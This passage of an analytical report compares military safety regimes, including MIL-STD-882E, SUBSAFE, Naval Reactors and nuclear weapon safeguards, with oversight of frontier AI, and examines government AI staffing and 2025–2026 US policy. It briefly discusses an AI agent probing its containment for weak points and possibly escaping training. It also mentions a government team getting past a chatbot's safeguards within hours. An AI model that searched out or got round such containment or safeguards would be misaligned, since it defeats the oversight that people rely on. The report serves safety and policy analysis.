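Hanford had spare fuel channels only because a few engineers were cautious. Armed forces have since tried to make such caution routine, with written rules, formal tests and officials who can delay a weapon. Some of these systems worked well for decades during the Cold War, and they are the best evidence that a state can stay disciplined about safety while competing with an enemy.

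### One hazard in the American standard

The Pentagon's general method is the standard MIL-STD-882. Under edition 882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), engineers identify hazards and rate how severe and how likely each possible accident is. They then reduce the risk, check that their measures work, and get a named official to accept whatever risk remains. Both the contractor and the government can see a log of every hazard.

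The worst of the four severity categories, "catastrophic", covers any accident that could kill someone or cost $10 million or more. The probability levels run from "frequent" down to "improbable", which generally means a chance of less than one in a million.

Suppose an army base wants driverless trucks to carry supplies past people on foot. A truck could run someone over, so the severity is "catastrophic". If that is likely to happen sometime in a truck's life, the probability is "occasional" and the risk is "High".

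The engineers have to consider remedies in a fixed order. They first try to eliminate the hazard, perhaps by replacing the truck with a conveyor belt. If they can't, they change the design, for example by lowering the truck's top speed. They then consider safety devices, such as a bumper that cuts the power on contact, followed by warnings, such as a siren. Signs, training and protective clothing come last, and engineers should avoid relying on them alone where an accident could kill someone.

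| Design | Severity | Probability | Risk | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck as first planned | Catastrophic | Occasional | High | The service's head of acquisition |
| Slower truck with a power-cutting bumper | Catastrophic | Remote | Serious | An executive above the programme manager |
| The same truck on a fenced road | Catastrophic | Improbable | Medium | The programme manager |
| Conveyor belt, no truck | None from trucks | Eliminated | None | Nobody |

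The last column follows a 2015 rule that appears in a presentation published by NDIA (2015), an association of defence companies. An official can accept a High or Serious risk only after a representative of the people exposed to it also agrees.

Engineers can't work out software's chance of failure from past records as they can for a brake. Instead, they grade software by the severity of the possible accident and by how much control it has. There are five levels of control. At the first and highest, nothing else can step in before the software causes an accident. At the second, an independent safeguard has time to act. At the third, someone or something else must complete each command, and there are several backups. At the fourth, the software only informs decisions, and at the fifth, it has no effect on safety.

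The truck with the bumper is at the second level, but its software still gets the strictest grade because the truck could kill someone. The developers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth. They could leave out the code analysis if a person had to approve every movement and there were enough backups. If they skip any required work, they must record the software's contribution to the risk as High. This rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead, whereas Challenger's engineers had to prove that a launch was unsafe.

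The standard has two weaknesses that matter for advanced AI. Its worst category has no upper limit, so an accident that kills one soldier and one that kills a million people get the same severity rating. If either is improbable, the risk is only Medium, and a programme manager can accept it. The standard also requires engineers to reduce risk only "within the constraints of cost, schedule, and performance", and a race tightens the schedule.

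### SUBSAFE

On 10 April 1963 the American nuclear submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people on board. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress that the navy thinks a pipe joint failed, incoming water short-circuited electrical equipment and shut down the reactor, and ice then blocked the system that should have emptied the ballast tanks. At Thresher's last shipyard visit, workers had tested 145 of about 3,000 such joints, on condition that this didn't delay the ship. Of those tested, 14% were substandard, which suggests the ship had more than 400 bad joints.

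The navy immediately limited how deep its submarines could dive, and within two months it had created the Submarine Safety Program, or SUBSAFE. The programme aims only to keep water out and to get the submarine back to the surface if some gets in. Shipyards must keep signed records of the material, work and tests for every part critical to those aims. The navy won't certify a submarine without these records, however good the work was. Anyone who later opens up a certified system must restore it and document it again.

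Three separate offices take part in certification. The programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule. A technical authority sets the engineering standards and decides whether to allow exceptions. A safety office audits the shipyards and the navy's own headquarters. Each can stop the process over an unresolved concern, so the programme manager can't waive a standard to meet a deadline.

Between 1915 and 1963 the navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. Since then it has lost one, the Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men and had no SUBSAFE certificate. This comparison overstates SUBSAFE's effect, because most of the 16 were primitive boats that sank before 1945. But three sank between 1945 and 1963, and at that rate the navy would have lost about ten since 1963.

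The Scorpion also shows how such a programme can weaken. According to an article in the Congressional Record (1999), she had a shortened overhaul, and leaking valves then restricted her to 300 feet, 200 feet less than the SUBSAFE limit at the time. The article quotes a warning that delaying the work another year could seriously jeopardise her condition. After she sank, the navy said she had been in excellent mechanical order. Sullivan thinks SUBSAFE wouldn't have prevented whatever sank her, but nobody has established the cause.

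In the mid-1980s a review found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success", and that people had begun to treat the standards as goals rather than requirements. The audit office became independent only in 1985. Even then, auditors missed fraud by a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, who falsified strength tests on more than 240 batches of submarine steel between 1985 and 2017.

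Private shipyards build America's nuclear submarines, so SUBSAFE is a success for a hybrid programme as well as for a state. The navy assigns a supervisor to each contractor, and its auditors watch work in progress.

### Naval Reactors

Hyman Rickover ran the navy's reactor programme, Naval Reactors, from the late 1940s until 1982. He held posts in both the navy and the civilian atomic agency, which made him hard to overrule. He interviewed every officer who wanted to run a reactor, and his own representatives at the shipyards reported directly to him. After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, Congress asked one of his successors to describe the programme's safety culture as an example for NASA (Bowman, 2003, *2003 Bowman Testimony House Committee on Science*).

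American naval reactors have run for more than 7,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident. This impressive record doesn't prove that the navy is safer than private owners. American power companies have had one large meltdown, at Three Mile Island, in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. If naval reactors had the same accident rate, the navy would still have about a one-in-four chance of a clean record so far.

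The Soviet navy is a more revealing comparison because it was state-owned, secret and part of the same arms race. In 1961 a cooling failure on the submarine K-19 killed eight men within weeks. In 1985 an explosion during refuelling near Vladivostok killed ten. Several Soviet nuclear submarines also sank. Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE did much of their work in secret too, and no outside regulator could shut either of them down. Rivalry, state ownership and secrecy therefore don't determine how careful a programme is.

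### Nuclear weapons

Safety and military strength mostly go together. A submarine that leaks, for example, is a bad weapon. But the two can conflict in nuclear weapons, which must always explode when the president orders it and never otherwise. Designers call this requirement "always/never." An extra switch makes an accident less likely, but the weapon won't work if the switch jams.

A nuclear weapon's chemical explosives have to go off in a precise pattern to squeeze the plutonium evenly. A crash or fire might set them off at one point instead. The American standard for *one-point safety* requires that such a detonation have no more than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a nuclear explosion bigger than four pounds of TNT.

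On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out. One went through most of its arming steps as it fell. A government engineer, Parker Jones, later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion. In January 1966 another B-52 collided with its refuelling plane over Palomares, Spain. The chemical explosives in two of its four bombs went off and scattered plutonium over farmland. Two years later a B-52 crashed on sea ice near Thule, Greenland, and the explosives in all four of its bombs went off. Neither accident caused a nuclear explosion, the outcome that one-point safety is designed to prevent. After Thule, the United States stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air.

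Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the weapons' non-nuclear parts, then developed a better safety system. A strong switch isolates the detonators and closes only when it receives a unique signal, and another component is sure to fail in a fire before the switch does. The first weapons with this system entered service in 1977. In 1990, a panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell reported to Congress that only about half of American weapons had it, and only about a quarter had explosives that resist going off in a crash. Sandia's engineers had been pressing for changes to the older weapons since 1974. The United States had thousands of warheads and could have refitted them a few at a time, so military need hardly explains the delay.

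The political scientist Scott Sagan offered an organisational explanation in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). Some researchers believed that organisations could run dangerous technology almost without accidents if their leaders put safety first, added backups and learned from mistakes. The sociologist Charles Perrow thought serious accidents were inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unforeseen ways and where trouble spreads too fast for people to stop. Sagan found many near misses in the records, although the absence of an accidental nuclear explosion seemed to support the more optimistic view.

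During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. Someone drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them. A backup created a similar danger at Thule, where a bomber circled so that its crew could check that the early-warning radar was still there if contact with it failed. If the bomber had crashed into the radar, commanders might have mistaken the accident for a Soviet attack.

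Sagan also thought that secrecy and loyalty kept military organisations from learning. Units had reasons to hide near misses or blame a junior operator, and commanders wanted their bombers ready. His findings are compatible with SUBSAFE's record, because a pipe joint interacts with far fewer things than a worldwide alert system. An AI model with access to many other computers is more like the alert system.

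### The Pentagon's testing office

Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it didn't trust the armed services to judge their own weapons. A letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) lists the failures that led to this decision, including M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and bad test results for the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. The director reports to the defense secretary and Congress. A major weapon can't enter full production until the office has reported on how it performed in realistic conditions. The office can't block a weapon, but its findings make a bad one harder to justify. In 1985 the defense secretary cancelled the Sergeant York after the army had spent about $1.8 billion on it.

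In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support. The office had 82 civilians at the time and was authorized to have 126, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Hegseth's memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), said that redundant work was slowing the delivery of weapons and that the reorganization would save more than $300 million a year.

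GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) acknowledges that the cuts streamlined some processes. But the remaining staff had more work than they could handle, and some had to oversee kinds of weapons they didn't know well. They lost access to test data for about two months when a support contract stopped. The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes to 173. Staff also feared that the services would use a fast-track purchasing route to avoid tests, and by February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 efforts on that route.

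By the end of July 2026, the office's public annual reports had disappeared from its website. The Pentagon defended its cuts to the office as a way to save money, according to Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*. GAO's evidence is mainly warnings from staff, and any rise in accidents would take longer to appear. Still, the episode shows that this kind of independence is fragile, because a two-page memo removed most of the civilian posts in an office that Congress had established by law.

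### Directive 3000.09

The testing office also has duties under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires approval from three senior officials before formal development of such a weapon, and from three again before troops receive it. Tests must show that the weapon works against enemies who adapt, and that it stays within the time and area its commander intended. If its algorithms or targets later change substantially, it needs both approvals again.

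Some weapons are exempt from this senior review, including supervised systems that protect bases and crewed ships from sudden attack. The directive itself doesn't apply to cyber weapons or unarmed systems, so it probably wouldn't cover the training of a frontier model, or a model that only proposed targets to human officers. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the Pentagon has said little about how it applies the review to particular weapons, so outsiders can't tell how strict it is.

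According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive and required him to review it every year after that. A week later, in a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego asked what would protect troops and allies if the revision shortened testing (Gallego, 2026). The deadline passed in early September. By early December there was still no public report of a new version, though the Pentagon may have issued one without announcing it. The Pentagon was also in a hurry to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo set near-term deadlines for it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2 December 2026).

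In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft bill that would write the review into law and create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The bill would also require the testing office to check that these weapons are robust. The Pentagon had just proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

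### Applying the methods to AI models

In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) argue that the traditional approach of "test now, deploy forever" is obsolete because generative models do many tasks and keep changing, while older military AI does one task and stays the same after testing. The Pentagon's AI strategy requires it to adopt frontier models within 30 days of release, and a Barrier Removal Board can waive testing rules that aren't set by law. Kane and Chaudhry support faster adoption but point out that the Pentagon hasn't expanded its evaluation capacity to match.

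SUBSAFE's rule that changed parts need new certification would be hard to apply to a model that changes every month. If the full set of checks took a month, each version would be due for replacement by the time it was certified. It might be more practical to certify the model's surroundings, such as its network connections, permissions and shutdown controls. Developers could then repeat the full checks only when these surroundings changed, and use shorter tests for each new version.

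This would also help with failures that nobody can list in advance. SUBSAFE's engineers don't have to predict every way a submarine might flood, because they also make sure it can return to the surface. Unlike seawater, an AI agent might search for weak points, so testers would have to attack their own containment, much as Directive 3000.09 requires tests against adaptive enemies. They would also have to repeat those attacks with each more capable model, since it might get past a barrier that held the previous one.

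The software rules in MIL-STD-882E are harder to adapt because a model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, which nobody can read the way engineers read a program's code. If the required analysis is impossible, a strict reading makes the risk High, and a senior official has to accept it. That seems a sensible default for AI that controls something deadly, but the official's acceptance could become a formality if every AI system got the same rating.

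Specialists have been trying to fill gaps in how MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard, covers AI. A presentation published by NDIA in 2023 noted that the standard had no guidance on machine learning. Another from NDIA in 2024 counted 62 gaps in the standard and described plans for a successor, 882F. The current edition requires engineers to assess hazards from AI and autonomy, according to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, but doesn't give them a method for doing so. Devoid and Middendorf, in *System Safety Process for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Uncrewed Systems*, argue that AI components need their own safety process. CSIS would treat the whole chain of software that leads to an attack as a weapon, which would bring models that advise human officers under weapons policy.

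### Conditions behind the successes

SUBSAFE and Naval Reactors both gave people who weren't responsible for the schedule the authority to stop work. Both also kept their staff and standards for decades, so they could learn from old mistakes. Their technology changed slowly enough for this experience to stay relevant, which may not be true of AI.

The people in charge of submarines also had a strong reason to care about safety. A reactor accident or a flood would kill American sailors and destroy an expensive weapon, and submarine designers and senior managers routinely go on sea trials themselves. By contrast, an unsafe bomb in storage did its owners no harm until there was an accident, and safety improvements to bombs took decades. Military users of AI would probably insist on models that follow instructions, because an unreliable model is a poor weapon. They might care less about containing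 a model during training, since it can seem useful until it escapes.

The submarine rivalry also had no point at which one side would win. If a new submarine arrived six months late, the navy could still use it for 30 years, and the submarines already at sea continued to deter the enemy. The same delay could be far more damaging in a race for a decisive strategic advantage.

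## Technical staff in governments and AI companies

SUBSAFE and Naval Reactors relied on navy engineers who understood submarines well enough to tell a shipyard it was wrong. Governments have far fewer people who could do the same for a frontier AI company. A government that only checks other people's models may need only one or two hundred specialists, but one that builds its own would need thousands of staff. OpenAI had about 4,000 in late 2025.

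### Pay, budgets and headcount

The top salary on the ordinary pay scale for American civil servants in Washington was $195,200 in 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year, more than seven times as much. A few star researchers raise that average, but the gap affects ordinary specialists too. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House committee that experts in testing AI could easily earn more at companies, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

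In the US government, the main team of such experts works at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. By October 2026 the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work with much more money.

| | CAISI, United States | AI Security Institute, United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding | $10 million from Congress, plus about $5 million from a temporary loan | £66 million (nearly $90 million) |
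| Staff | Probably a few dozen | More than 100 technical staff |
| Leader in 2026 | Acting director, who also runs the parent institute | Interim director, formerly chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ |

The British figures come from the AI Security Institute itself. CAISI's staff count is a rough estimate based on Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which puts the British institute's staff at more than three times CAISI's.

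IFP, a think tank in Washington, estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it, and that a minimal version would cost $26 million. The president requested $27 million for 2027, while a House bill would allow $20 million. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need close to $100 million.

A lack of money may limit CAISI as much as a lack of applicants does. Its agent security team, which studies dangers such as attackers taking control of AI agents, is not hiring, according to the careers page of NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI. The centre has also struggled to keep a director. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that CAISI hired and fired one within days in April, and that his replacement resigned a few months later.

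The government lost many other technical staff in 2025. In February, Fortune (2025) described reports of a plan to fire up to 500 of NIST's 3,400 employees, mainly those still on probation. NIST dismissed only about 70 in the first round. Firing recent hires is especially damaging to a new field such as AI testing. Axios' *Trump firings could derail AI action plan* (2025) reported that the Commerce Department laid off 440 to 600 people in October, including some at NIST, before a judge temporarily blocked the dismissals.

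The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect power grids, banks and other essential services, lost more than a thousand people. It has begun to rebuild, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in September in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*.

### How a shortage of experts becomes a safety problem

Without enough experts, a government may fail to notice a danger in time to prepare for it. IFP argues that this happened in April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to carry out large cyberattacks by itself. People had warned for more than a year that models were approaching this point, but the White House had to set up a task force in a hurry. Weeks later, CISA still had no access to the model.

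Transformer found that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT 5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute discovered and none from CAISI, though CAISI may have reported some privately. The British team can find faults that a developer has missed. It got past the safeguards on a new version of ChatGPT in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

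An understaffed government also has to trust the developer's own tests. The FAA lets aircraft makers do much of the certification of their own planes, and its acting head told Congress in 2019 that doing it all in-house would take about 10,000 more employees. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to a fault in the 737 MAX's flight-control software and considered the result catastrophic. A House investigation found that four Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this and didn't tell the agency. The software later contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

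The American government depends on AI developers in a similar way. In September 2026 President Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing", and ABC News reported in November that his administration had not said how it would monitor them.

Contractors may even decide what the government needs. In 2002 the US Coast Guard had too few procurement specialists to modernise its fleet, so it hired a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman to choose the equipment and manage the work. The companies lengthened eight old patrol boats, whose hulls then buckled. The Coast Guard withdrew all eight from service in 2006 and took back control of the programme the next year.

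AI companies have started to write some of the government's tests. In October 2026 Scale AI published a test of the risks models pose in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the test as a way to help agencies judge those risks. Meta, which trains its own frontier models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. The test may still be good, but CAISI needs its own chemistry experts to check it.

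Officials who don't understand the work also find it hard to challenge an optimistic schedule. NASA and its contractors cut the Shuttle workforce from about 30,000 in 1993 to about 17,500 in 2002. When foam hit Columbia the next year, the engineer who estimated the damage had used the computer model only twice before. The model predicted that the foam could have broken through the heat-resistant tiles, but the engineers discounted this prediction because the model usually overestimated damage. Managers with a deadline accepted the engineers' reassuring conclusion.

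In May 2026, the Pentagon raised the number of frontier AI suppliers on its most secret networks from one to eight without expanding its evaluation capacity to match. Kane and Chaudhry note that it then missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. The schedule was therefore too optimistic, though missing the deadline was safer than rushing the demonstrations.

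When a government lacks experts, each company's own staff are the main check on its models in a corporate race. In a state-led race, officials would depend on the same kind of staff but could also order them to continue the work.

### Citizenship and security clearances

A secret project could hire from a smaller group of people than a company can, because normally only American citizens can get a security clearance. The government can give a non-citizen limited access in rare cases, but not to Top Secret information.

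Many leading AI researchers in the United States come from other countries. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers with papers at a major AI conference in 2022. Among the top fifth who worked at American institutions, 38% took their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. These figures include researchers at universities, and many of the researchers have since become citizens. If 60 of a company's 100 researchers were born abroad and half of those had become citizens, a citizens-only project would lose 30 people, not counting anyone who refused to join or failed a background check.

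Citizens also have to wait for security clearances. In September 2026, CISA had about 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance while it was trying to replace staff it had lost. Having close relatives in China could slow a check or lead officials to refuse a clearance. A project started in a hurry might have to begin training models before some of its safety specialists were cleared to work on it.

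### Recruiting for a national project

The Manhattan Project overcame similar problems. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he started the first nuclear reactor in December 1942. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the army, ordered security officers to clear Robert Oppenheimer despite his past connections with Communists. A determined government can bend its own rules, though the project also let in Klaus Fuchs, who passed information about the bomb to the Soviet Union.

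Pay was less of an obstacle for the Manhattan Project. Los Alamos based its scientists' salaries on what their universities had paid them, and no company was offering them much more to build atomic bombs. Many had fled Europe and feared that Germany would get the bomb first. AI researchers may not feel the same about a race with China, especially those who grew up there.

Britain's recent experience suggests that a government can still attract good people without matching company pay. In 2025 the AI Security Institute advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000. Its chief technology officer used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. CAISI has strong people too, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning models with human intentions. But these institutes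 recruit dozens of people who want to work on safety, which is much easier than recruiting thousands to build a model.

A government that needed thousands of technical staff could take over the companies' existing teams, or leave them with their employers and pay for their work through contracts. Contractors' employees could keep their private salaries, so a hybrid programme would largely avoid the federal pay limits. The government already borrows some company staff. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes an arrangement in which Anthropic engineers work with the National Security Agency. The army has also given reserve commissions to technology executives, including the chief technology officers of Palantir and Meta (Stan, 2026, *Big Tech execs join Army Reserve as conflict concerns grow*). Ethics groups have questioned the executives' conflicts of interest.

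### Whether safety norms would survive the move

Staff who joined a military project might not be typical of AI company employees. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let the contract lapse. If a national project took over a company, some employees who object to military work would probably leave. They might include many of the people most willing to object to a dangerous training run, though people who oppose military uses of AI don't necessarily worry about containment.

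Scientists can bargain over working conditions before they join. The army first planned to put the scientists at Los Alamos in uniform. The physicist Robert Bacher accepted his job on the condition that he would resign the day the laboratory became military, and it stayed civilian. AI researchers could refuse to join a project unless it adopted rules for pausing and protected people who raised concerns. They would lose much of that bargaining power once the project had their knowledge and a trained model.

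Bacher's colleagues had less success when they objected later. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944, after learning that Germany had given up on the bomb. Security officers suspected him of spying, and he had to agree not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. In July 1945, 70 scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory signed a petition against using the bomb before Japan had a chance to surrender on public terms. The petition never reached President Truman, and the army classified it.

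Employees of AI companies can resign more openly than government staff. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's safety research, left in 2024, publicly criticised the company's priorities and joined Anthropic within weeks. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026, for reasons they dispute, may make others more cautious about speaking up. But staff at a single classified project could not criticise it publicly or leave for a competitor.

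A reputation for caution could even count against someone in government. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days as head of CAISI. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Congressman Ro Khanna asked the Commerce Department about the removal in August 2026 and wrote that many people believed the same (Khanna, 2026).

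### Special pay and the Strategic Reserve

The US government acknowledged its shortage of AI specialists in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) told agencies to use special hiring and pay rules to recruit them faster. It also told the Office of Personnel Management, the government's personnel agency, to "initiate efforts" within 120 days to set up an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of outside experts. Agencies can carry out these instructions only if Congress has provided the money.

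The 120 days ended on 3 October. Wolfram (2026) reports in *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency* that the personnel agency briefly published a draft recruitment website for the reserve on 1 December, apparently by mistake. Volunteers would keep their jobs and advise the Defense Department in emergencies. They would need to be citizens with security clearances. The agency was still working on conflict-of-interest rules. There is no public sign that the reserve has any members.

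Officials said volunteers would never advise on matters involving their own employers. This is sensible, but only a few companies train frontier models. If one company's model escaped, the people who knew it best could not advise through the reserve, and most of the remaining experts would work for its competitors.

ARI, an advocacy group, points out in *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?* that the reserve also has no money or legal basis of its own, so a new president could easily end it. The group wants Congress to establish a reserve of experts who already have clearances, and to exempt AI specialists in national security from federal pay limits.

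Ordinary recruitment has brought in more people. The US Tech Force, which brings engineers into government for two years, had taken on about 500 people by mid-November, according to *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* (Robles, 2026). The Pentagon launched its own branch of the programme, called War Force, in June (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*). These engineers work across many agencies, and few are likely to be specialists in testing frontier models. No public count exists of the AI specialists agencies have hired with special pay.

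Two-year appointments can bring recent knowledge from companies into government. But an engineer who expects to return to the industry may hesitate to criticise a future employer, and will leave at about the time they have learned how the agency works.

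## What governments and AI companies did in 2025 and 2026

By 2026 the American government and the frontier AI companies had both set deadlines, dealt with outside testers, had failures to report and faced objections, so we can compare what they did. The comparison is uneven because the Pentagon, the main state actor, buys frontier models and mostly doesn't train them. Its record is better evidence of how a government in a hurry uses AI than of how one would build AI.

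### Deadlines

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. It describes military AI as a race and instructs staff to accept that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy doesn't define *alignment*, which AI researchers use to mean making a model pursue the goals its developers intend. Hegseth may have meant only agreement among the Pentagon's own offices. Either way, the rest of the document puts speed first. It groups test and evaluation with "policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", and calls for officials to approach risk as if the country were at war.

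The strategy requires the Pentagon to be able to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. As written, this covers many of the Pentagon's own safety rules, including the hazard standard MIL-STD-882E. Officials must also report each month on how fast the main projects deploy their systems, and future funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and how much it helps the mission. The strategy doesn't require officials to count errors or accidents, so an office that spent two months looking for faults would look worse than one that didn't.

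There is a real reason for the 30-day goal. If a full evaluation took two months and a company released a new model every three, troops would get each model only a month before its successor came out. The 30 days also start at public release, after the developer has run its own tests. But those tests are unlikely to show how well a model does a military job such as picking out targets.

Companies' safety policies commit them to testing but also make allowances for competition. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Time magazine reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance, partly because one company's pause would do little good if its rivals continued. But two months later Anthropic withheld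 its Mythos Preview model from general release, which shows that a company in a race will sometimes delay its best product.

These documents alone don't show that the Pentagon is in more of a hurry than the companies. Hegseth's strategy is public, but companies rarely publish the deadlines their executives set for staff.

### What NSPM-11 removed and required

In NSPM-11, President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 to all the national security agencies, the White House promises to secure "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". This is the aim of a state-led race, pursued through a hybrid programme in which agencies are to adapt commercial or openly available models and may develop their own where commercial ones don't suit the mission.

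The memorandum rescinded President Biden's memorandum of October 2024 and the guidance based on it. Biden's memorandum had made the Commerce Department's testing centre the main contact for voluntary tests of frontier models before release. The guidance had banned some uses of AI in national security and required risk assessments and tests for others. The executive branch had imposed these rules on itself, so a new president could remove them in one sentence. The same agencies had quite different instructions 20 months earlier, which is also a reason not to treat one administration's conduct as typical of "the state".

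Specialists disagree about how much the memorandum changed. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the civil-liberties group EPIC accused the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official under Biden, and Vinh Nguyen, the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, gave separate assessments. Horowitz found more continuity than change. He approved of making commanders responsible for how their units use AI, but questioned whether anyone would trust this White House to carry the policy out. Nguyen pointed out that the memorandum moved testing from a civilian standards body into the security agencies and made assurance a term of their contracts.

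The memorandum's new safety duties are substantial on paper, but the public text sets no test that a model has to pass and names nobody who can block a deployment. Agencies must make sure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, where "controllable" means that people can monitor and correct a system. Officials had 120 days to write standard testing methods and a joint strategy for managing AI risks. The memorandum also called for a test range, if Congress provides the money. The public text defines "AI incident response" but never uses the term, although a classified annex may.

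Another clause requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a model that troops depend on unless the government knows and approves. Soldiers would be in danger if a supplier could switch off their equipment during a battle. But a developer that discovered a serious fault in a model already in use would also have to persuade officials before it could disable or materially change the model.

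Kane and Chaudhry consider these the right priorities but doubt that the Pentagon can act on them. The memorandum does not assign responsibility for assurance to an office or provide money for it. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Office began developing better testing processes in the spring of 2026, then lost staff to a resignation scheme and a return-to-office order. The main testing office had already lost about half its staff. Congress had authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a committee to oversee military AI, but by August the deadlines had passed and the Pentagon had set up none of the three.

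Kane and Chaudhry overstate NSPM-11 when they say it mandates deployment within a month. Its public text only calls for frontier models "without delay", and the 30-day target comes from Hegseth's strategy. Chaudhry also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Still, both want the Pentagon to adopt military AI widely, and they think poor testing will make commanders distrust it.

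### Outside testers

The Pentagon tests models before it uses them. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, describes how cloud companies and the Pentagon tested each new version of Anthropic's Claude models before approving it. Anthropic neither ran nor supervised the evaluation, which made it more independent than a company's tests of its own models.

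Kane and Chaudhry, however, found that the Pentagon relies on benchmarks from its suppliers. Both accounts could be true, because they may describe different kinds of test. A security test checks whether a model endangers the network it runs on, while a capability test checks whether the model does its job and how it fails. Kane and Chaudhry think the Pentagon can safely speed up security approvals only if it keeps a separate capability test, which it doesn't have the staff to carry out.

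In the latest public comparison, from 2024, the Pentagon's targeting system, Maven, identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. At that rate, people would have to catch about 400 errors in every 1,000 identifications. In the 2026 campaign against Iran, the military used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Maven may have improved a great deal since 2024, but nobody outside the programme can tell.

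Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside testers more access in the autumn of 2026. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four groups can publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

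These evaluators can look inside a company while it is still developing a model, which few outsiders could do in a classified project. But the companies let them in voluntarily and could presumably stop renewing the agreements. Their access also doesn't give them the power to halt a training run. In some ways they are weaker than the board that monitors American nuclear weapons plants, which has a legal right to information. Even that board struggled to get what it asked for in 2026.

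### Reporting failures

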